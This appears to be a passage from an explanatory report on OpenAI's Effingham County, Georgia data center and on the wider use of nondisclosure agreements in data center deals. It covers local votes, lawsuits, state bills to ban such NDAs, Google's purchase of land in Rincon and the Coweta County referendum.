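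On that date, commissioners unanimously approved the plan, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026). OpenAI had extended its 20-foot earth berm and a strip of vegetation meant to dampen sound. Burdette said he was now "much more at ease." In July he had told residents to trust their leaders, so his demand for better noise protection suggests the pressure had some effect, even if the election also played a part.

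The delay probably did not cause the increase from four buildings to six, because the plan the Effingham Herald published in late October already showed six.

Opponents in the audience shouted "shame, shame." One of them, 89-year-old Barbara Crowder, told commissioners that approving the project was "a big sin." Burdette replied, "It's not just you," and said he often heard from constituents who supported OpenAI because of the free school lunches and the prospect of lower taxes.

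The commission also voted 4-1 to wait until January to consider a moratorium on future data centers, the AJC reported. Commissioners wanted to hear from the county's cities and have their lawyers refine the wording. Beth Helmly, who had been asking for a moratorium since August, voted no and said commissioners could amend the moratorium later. A proposal to require public review of future data centers was due for a vote on December 3.

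| Subject | Position after the November votes |
|---|---|
| Location, floor space and power supply | Same as in July |
| OpenAI's tax discount | Still 50% for 15 years |
| Layout | Six buildings instead of four |
| Noise protection | Longer berm and vegetative buffer |
| Land sale and MOU | In effect while a judge considers whether to void them |
| Moratorium on other data centers in Effingham | Tabled until January |
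| Start of construction | Early 2027 |

Opponents ran a write-in candidate for the county commission and lost, though almost 1,000 people wrote in the candidate's name. But David Dillie, a 24-year-old Democrat who opposes the campus, defeated a seven-term Republican in the state House district that includes the site. Dillie, however, mainly credited Republican attack ads with making him known, and a dozen Democrats took Republican seats across Georgia, so his victory was not a referendum on OpenAI. Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms proposed a data center moratorium during her campaign, which could affect future projects more than anything Effingham's commissioners do.

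### Was the secrecy the problem, or the data center?

Many residents would have opposed the campus no matter how they had learned of it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia* (2026) cited a Politico/Public First poll in which 24% of Americans supported having a data center within three miles of their home, down from 37% in January. At the open house, 19-year-old Katie Broome carried a sign saying the future "doesn't need to be AI." She was also tired of warehouses and truck traffic. By the August workshop, residents were asking mostly about noise, radiation and fire.

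Concern about data centers also drove the coastal moratoriums more than anger at Effingham's officials did. By the day of the open house, Port Wentworth had passed one and Bulloch County was discussing one, according to The Current GA. OpenAI's announcement then prompted others to act. Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, said the city had to set its own rules "before the market sets it for us," according to The Current GA (2026). By mid-November, eight of the 15 counties along Interstate 95 had moratoriums. These governments wanted the time that Effingham had not given itself to write rules before a company arrived.

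Still, secrecy made the opposition broader and angrier. It gave people like the Barbers, who support AI, a reason to join people who do not. Residents who "might not otherwise have much in common" formed a group in August, according to the Effingham Herald's *Protect Effingham Alliance Forms Amid OpenAI Data Center Concerns*. Secrecy also made them less willing to believe officials' assurances about water and noise. All three lawsuits challenge the process, but that is weaker evidence of what people cared about most, because disliking data centers is not grounds for a lawsuit.

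Voters in Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, have forced a January referendum on whether to repeal the zoning for a planned $17 billion campus, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Google confirms it will develop $17B data center near Augusta* (2026). The public zoning decision there gave opponents something to challenge by ballot. In Effingham, where OpenAI needed no rezoning, opponents went to court.

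### Google buys land in Rincon

On November 17, Effingham's commissioners said they were unaware of any additional data centers. On December 3, the Effingham Herald reported that Google had bought land in Rincon. The site covers nearly 800 acres of the Georgia International Rail Park and is five miles north of OpenAI's site. Because it lies within Rincon's city limits, a county moratorium probably would not have applied to it.

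According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the newspaper published its story before Google contacted local elected officials, and Google's confirmation came on Friday, December 4. The Effingham Herald's *Google Buys Rincon Property, Eyes Effingham Data Center Campus* (2026) already included a confirmation from the company. Mayor Kevin Exley said he first spoke to Google's leadership that Friday afternoon, less than an hour before he held a news conference. The city had learned of the deal only that week, according to *Google buys nearly 800 acres for a data center in Rincon* (Magtoto, 2026).

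Exley took questions for nearly an hour. "We have nothing to hide," he said, and promised to share information as it became available. He expects Google to meet city officials in January and has pledged to hold town halls as its plans develop, according to the Effingham Herald's *Google Data Center in Rincon* (2026). Google has not said how large the data center would be or when it would open, and local officials have not yet discussed tax incentives with the company.

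Rincon's residents therefore have an important advantage over those who attended OpenAI's open house, because they know which company is coming before officials negotiate with it. They know this mainly because of a weekly newspaper. Google bought the land without telling the mayor, so he had little to keep secret. Near Augusta, the public knew about a planned data center campus from April 2025, but Google did not identify itself as the user until July 2026.

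Exley is also not neutral. He said he was enthusiastic about the jobs and that Google intended to be "a great partner." Another company had shown interest in Rincon in 2025, and city officials had toured data centers in Atlanta and Northern Virginia to prepare. In Virginia, Exley went undercover to a cafe near a data center and asked residents about it, and one told him the loudest noise came from the garbage trucks.

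Exley's promise will mean more if he keeps it once the talks begin. Google may ask city officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and he has not said publicly whether he would refuse. He also can't speak for the development authority, which can negotiate tax relief separately. The town halls will give residents a real say only if they take place before the city or the authority commits to terms.

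## Is it usual to keep such projects secret, and is it justified?

NDAs are common in data center deals, though nobody has a reliable national count. Companies have some good reasons for confidentiality while they compare sites, but few of those reasons still applied in Effingham by the spring of 2026. State legislators have mostly proposed banning NDAs, but a ban would probably have changed less in Effingham than requiring the development authority to publish the deal before voting on it.

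### How common are the agreements?

Brandt Herndon told the Effingham Herald that about 75% of the companies the authority works with require an NDA while they choose a site. "That's how all development authorities operate, not only in Georgia but in every state," he said. The figure is his estimate and covers every kind of company, not just data center developers.

Reporters and researchers who counted data center NDAs found them in roughly half or more of the cases they examined. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in a majority, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies, which can hide the developer's identity.

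In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found NDAs in 25 of 31 cases, but sources differ on what the cases were. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes them as data center projects, and Bisnow describes them as local officials. *The Secret Cost of Data Centers*, published by Boondoggle, a newsletter critical of corporate subsidies, describes them as communities and calls the number a likely undercount.

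Wisconsin Watch found nondisclosure agreements in four of the seven major projects pending in Wisconsin, WPR reported. *Out of the conversation* (Turner, 2026) found them in four of nine Pennsylvania projects on the governor's fast track for permits. Turner's news outlet had requested records from the municipalities, and officials in a fifth municipality stopped responding.

None of these looks like a random sample. Reporters tend to examine large or disputed projects, where NDAs may be more common, and records requests miss any agreement that officials don't hand over. Michigan Public reported that requests in Louisiana turned up at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024. But those NDAs covered many types of project, and nobody knows how many similar projects went ahead without an NDA.

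Herndon's "every state" is also an overstatement, at least for data centers. In McFarland's *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026), heads of local governments in the areas of Wyoming with many data centers said they had never signed such an agreement.

### Why companies ask for confidentiality

Developers usually approach a town's economic development office while they are still comparing sites. Stacie McDonald, who helps developers communicate with residents, said they don't want competing towns to know which properties they are considering. They also want to protect the names of possible tenants, their financing and their engineering designs, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). The Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026)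 describes how secrecy can also help a company get better deals on land and subsidies, or play one location off against another.

Developers worry that landowners will raise their prices once they learn that a rich company needs their property. This risk is greatest when a developer must buy a site piece by piece from many owners, but OpenAI had only one seller. Residents allege that a purchase agreement was made in May. If it fixed the price, publicity could not have raised it afterward, yet the secrecy lasted until July.

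Secrecy probably strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position at the county's expense. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, told Michigan Public that companies control information "so they have an advantage." If officials in the places competing with Effingham had also signed NDAs, they couldn't have told the authority what they had offered. The authority would then have had little way to judge whether it needed to offer such a large tax discount.

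A company may also have secrets that rivals could use, such as the design of its cooling system or its computers. An NDA can protect those without hiding the whole project. The authority could have announced that an unnamed company was considering a very large data center at the industrial park. Residents near Augusta, for example, knew of a planned campus before they knew it was for Google.

If the Effingham plan had been made public without the company's name, people might still have guessed that it was OpenAI, because few companies could use 3.2 gigawatts of electricity. Rivals would then have learned something about OpenAI's plans, which would have hurt the company. But residents could have asked about noise, water and taxes without knowing the name.

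Companies that relocate sometimes want to keep the news from their workers to avoid alarming them. That reason didn't apply to OpenAI, which was building a new campus and had no workforce nearby.

Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data center developer Applied Digital, gave Michigan Public a different reason for secrecy. His company is publicly traded, and a local official who knew about a new campus before investors did could break insider-trading rules without realizing it. That is a good reason to keep quiet for a short time, but also to announce early, since an official can't gain an unfair advantage from information that everyone has. Cummins said he would love to stop using NDAs "because it just feels sneaky to people."

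Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, argued that NDAs make officials better informed. She said that companies share more when promised confidentiality, and that more people can join the discussions. Her argument is plausible but doesn't fit Effingham very well, because OpenAI showed its Texas campus to county commissioners who, according to their chairman, had not signed anything.

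### Would OpenAI have gone elsewhere?

Commissioner Roger Burdette feared that publicity would scare OpenAI away. If he was right, secrecy may have secured about $870 million in tax payments for the county over 15 years.

Other places have kept large projects without secrecy. In West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, where a company is building a $10 billion data center, parish President Kenny Havard chose not to sign an NDA. The parish posted its agreements on power and water, its land appraisals and the signed deal on its website. Havard told Michigan Public that an NDA might be necessary if a company shares proprietary information, but that land sales and tax incentives "should be out in the open." Residents still worry about water, noise and the incentives, but they can read what the parish agreed to.

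OpenAI has also benefited from a project that went through a public fight. In September 2025, commissioners in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter, a complex that Oracle will operate on OpenAI's behalf. Supporters and opponents packed the meeting, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Environmental group sues county over Project Jupiter financing*. The developers stayed despite the opposition and started building. The comparison is imperfect because the developers were companies other than OpenAI and the vote was not especially open. An environmental group has sued to void the approvals, alleging that commissioners closed part of the meeting without properly saying why.

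Tucson, Arizona, is the best example of what officials fear from publicity. Amazon Web Services and the developer Beale Infrastructure spent nearly two years negotiating a $3.6 billion campus there behind NDAs, according to Noël's *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Boondoggle reported that residents learned of Amazon's involvement only after a document was mistakenly sent to a journalist who had requested records. The city council then voted unanimously to drop the project.

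But the Tucson council rejected Amazon's project after residents objected, partly because they knew so little about it. Disclosing Amazon's name did not end the project. Officials who keep a project secret to prevent such a rejection are protecting it from their own constituents, which is much harder to defend than protecting a company's trade secrets. Eric Johnson, the Effingham board member who said residents would have rejected the data center, seems to have had this possibility in mind.

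In a Quinnipiac University poll from the fall of 2026, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data center in their community, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers*. Officials can argue that the loudest residents don't always represent the rest. Ralph Hennessy, who runs a development board in central Louisiana, described the angry crowd at a town hall there as "a vocal minority." He may have been right about that crowd, but officials who expect residents to object are usually being realistic, and they could hear residents' reasons at a public hearing.

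### What secrecy costs

Hennessy's board approved a data center in Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people, in much the same way that Effingham's authority approved OpenAI's. State officials began signing NDAs with Applied Digital in December 2024, and every member of the local board signed one in January 2026. The board approved the deal on April 23 at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced it in May, and residents got a town hall in June. Even then, officials and the company refused to release a study that they said showed negligible environmental impact.

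Residents of both places could ask questions only after officials had committed themselves. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy from Boyce who welcomed the jobs, said the information should have come out "before decisions were made, not after." A town hall held that late can improve the details, but officials have to defend a contract they have already signed.

An NDA can also keep officials from consulting each other. David Mitchell, then the mayor of Columbiana, Alabama, signed one with the developer DigiPowerX without telling the city council or the public. *An Alabama Mayor Signed an NDA With a Data Center Developer* (Hedgepeth, 2026) reports that the agreement covered any information the developer considered confidential and required Mitchell to hold that information "for the sole and exclusive benefit" of the developer. If Mitchell followed the agreement strictly, he could not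 have asked the council whether the project was a good idea.

Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026) reports that in South Bend, Indiana, where Amazon has invested more than $13 billion, elected officials said local government employees couldn't answer questions about the project because they had signed NDAs. The elected officials therefore knew less about the project than those employees did.

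Local governments need more advice on these deals than they usually have. The Federation of American Scientists began interviewing experts and searching for signed data center agreements in early 2026. Its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* says that best practices were not readily available and the agreements were hard to find. Effingham's officials got some help by talking to their counterparts in Abilene, but the authority still approved a tax formula it had to correct six weeks later.

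Sometimes residents have to sue to see the NDAs. In Ascension Parish, Louisiana, two environmental groups asked for the agreements behind a 17,000-acre industrial park, and the parish refused. Judge Cody Martin ordered the parish to release them because it had not followed the steps state law requires before claiming confidentiality. The parish has appealed, which delays the release, according to Business Report's *A court fight over Ascension NDAs tests Louisiana's public records law*.

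The Ascension case depends on an exemption that Louisiana created in 2024 for economic development negotiations. Pam Spees, the plaintiffs' lawyer, says a government that uses it must give notice when negotiations begin and declare which records it will keep confidential. If Georgia had the rule she describes, Effingham's residents would have learned in the fall of 2025 that the authority was negotiating with someone.

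### What happens to an official who refuses?

Charlie Schilling, president of the county commission in Washington County, Ohio, signed an NDA with a company planning a data center in Waterford. When residents complained, he said that without signing, "I don't have an opportunity to address the concerns of the community," according to Development Docket's *Daily Brief* (2026). Annie Harala, who chairs the St. Louis County Board in Minnesota, made a similar argument. She told The Minnesota Star Tribune that she signed an NDA to learn about a project the company had not yet committed to.

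The experience of a Pennsylvania official named High gives this argument some support. High refused to sign an NDA with the power company Talen because it would have meant hiding a project from constituents. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that High and Talen never met, and that High found out months later that Talen was building a data center. High therefore had no early chance to influence the plan.

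Schilling later told the developers that he would not sign any development agreement until they held a public meeting. His NDA limited what he could reveal, but he could still decide when to commit the county. Herndon could likewise have told OpenAI in October 2025 that his board would not vote until residents had seen the proposal. OpenAI might have objected, but it would have had to weigh a few months of publicity against the risk of losing a site with the land, zoning and electricity it needed.

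A county that refuses to sign a secrecy agreement risks losing the project to another county. A state law would reduce that risk by barring all counties in the state from offering secrecy. The company could still choose another state, so the best protection would be a federal law or a promise from the companies.

### What the companies have promised

Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October, the day after Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, asked it and three other companies for copies of their NDAs. Amazon's policy covers dealings with public utilities but applies only to new agreements.

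OpenAI made its own promise of greater transparency on November 5, two days after voters across the country had elected critics of data centers. *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026) reports that the company said it had been working on the announcement for months. Voters sided against data centers on 40 of the 41 ballot measures about them that week, according to The Standard's *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters' view of data centers*.

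OpenAI also wants lawmakers to restrict NDAs. In its press release, it committed to "giving residents a say while plans can still change," Shapero reports in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as 'compute campuses,' unveils new framework*. Effingham residents had heard at the open house that the campus was a done deal.

OpenAI's promise to drop NDAs covers future campuses that it both owns and operates, with exceptions for security and trade secrets, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026). It therefore leaves out projects like the one in Wisconsin where OpenAI's partners signed two NDAs with a state agency. It might not have covered the Effingham campus either, because in July OpenAI was still looking for a partner to build and operate it.

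### State bans on NDAs

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills to restrict data center NDAs, but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed one, according to Amy Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). Business groups opposed the bills.

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would ban agreements that restrict public information about data centers of 100 megawatts or more. The state senate passed it 20-0 and the house 37-3 (LegiScan, *DE SB312*, 2026). The bill's official summary lists state agencies, counties and municipalities as the bodies covered, so similar wording in Georgia might not have applied to a separate body such as Effingham's development authority.

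The Georgia General Assembly also considered two bills. *Senate Bill 421* explicitly named authorities, but would have banned only NDAs about electricity or water use. *Senate Bill 436* had a similar ban that did not mention authorities, and would also have paused new sales tax exemptions for data center equipment. Both died in committee, on April 2, 2026 according to BillTrack50 (2026), during OpenAI's talks with the authority.

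Senate Bill 421 might have helped a little, because anyone who learned that a project needed 3.2 gigawatts would have known it was a data center. But the bill would only have stopped officials from promising secrecy. They still would not have had to disclose anything, and Herndon had signed his NDA before legislators introduced the bill.

Other states have tried different approaches:

- Pennsylvania's house passed a bill to ban data center NDAs with public agencies and sent it to the senate, according to KYW Newsradio's *Pa. bill would prohibit NDAs between data center developers and municipalities*. In August, Governor Josh Shapiro banned them at the agencies he oversees, which leaves out townships and counties.
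- Oklahoma's house voted 82-0 for a bill under which no public official "shall be required to sign" an NDA about certain projects, according to OK Energy Today's *State House supports bill to stop data center non-disclosure agreements* (2026). That wording could still let officials sign voluntarily.
- Minnesota's bill would apply to development projects of all kinds, not just data centers, LexisNexis reported. A house committee approved it in March.
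- Utah's proposal would have made data center NDAs void and forced governments to publish any they had signed, according to the Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026).
- Florida enacted a data center law in May, but legislators left out the NDA ban that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted. Companies can keep their plans quiet for a year, according to Sexton (2026), in *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*.

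Florida's time limit would have made no difference in Effingham because the talks lasted about nine months. Utah's publication rule might have helped the most, since residents could have learned that an agreement with OpenAI existed.

U.S. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio introduced a bill that includes a ban on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) (Office of Congressman Greg Landsman, *Landsman Leads New Bill Requiring Big Tech to Pay for Data Centers*). Another bill, the *No Data Center NDAs Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would apply only to members of Congress.

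More basically, a ban on NDAs doesn't require officials to disclose what they know. Several Effingham officials knew about OpenAI for months and kept quiet without having signed anything. A ban would have freed Herndon to talk, but he and the commissioners might still have chosen not to. In Rincon, Google bought land without telling the mayor, so there was no NDA to ban.

### Publishing the deal before the vote

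Public Citizen wants states to require public notice whenever a local government acts on a data center application, including a tax abatement. Such a rule would apply whether or not officials were willing to talk. It would have covered the July 21 vote, unlike a rule limited to rezonings.

The length of the notice matters too. Supervisors in Pima County, which includes Tucson, added a 90-day "sunshine period" to the county's NDA policy, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Such periods require governments to release project documents. If Georgia required 90 days' notice before any vote on incentives, Effingham's authority would have had to publish its agreement by April 22 to vote on July 21.

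It could not have done that, because OpenAI did not offer an official agreement until about late June, according to County Manager Tim Callanan. The vote would have had to wait until about late September, which would still have fit OpenAI's schedule, since the company was prepared to sign in October. Residents could have used that time to press for better terms.

The drawbacks of a publication rule are that companies might prefer a state without one and opponents would have more time to organize. The rule also would not have let residents stop the campus if the board still approved the deal. Conditional-use zoning would have let the elected commissioners refuse the campus after a public hearing, but that hearing would not necessarily have come before the authority agreed to the taxes. Effingham needed both a publication rule for the tax deal and conditional-use zoning for the land-use decision.

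### The Coweta referendum

Voters in Coweta County will decide on January 12, 2027, whether to cancel the zoning for Project Sail, the $17 billion campus planned there. County commissioners rezoned more than 800 acres for it in April 2026 by a vote of 3-2. A "yes" vote would repeal that decision and ban data centers and cryptocurrency facilities from every zoning district in the county, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

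Opponents forced the vote through Georgia's Home Rule provision, which lets residents petition to change county laws. They needed signatures from 10% of Coweta's registered voters, or 10,971 people. They submitted 14,820, and the county's elections director verified enough of them. The developer, Atlas Development, argued that residents could not use the provision this way, but Probate Judge Carrie Markham rejected the argument.

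Such petitions rarely lead to a vote, but courts have generally upheld the referendums that do take place. Voters in McIntosh County, on the Georgia coast, used a referendum to repeal zoning that would have allowed large vacation homes on Sapelo Island, home to a Gullah Geechee community descended from enslaved people. Two days after the results, the county commission adopted new zoning that allowed only modest houses.

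Effingham's residents had no rezoning to repeal, but they could try to copy the second half of Coweta's measure and remove data centers from the county's permitted uses. If they also needed signatures from 10% of registered voters, they would need fewer than 7,500, since the county has about 75,000 residents. More than 10,000 people signed the petition against OpenAI's campus in its first few days, though many may not be registered voters in Effingham.

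A win would block later data centers on land the county zones. It would not cancel OpenAI's land purchase or tax agreement, and OpenAI could still invoke its approved site plan. Coweta County may face such a dispute first, because Project Sail already has the rezoning that voters may revoke, and commissioners there have said they expect legal challenges over the referendum.
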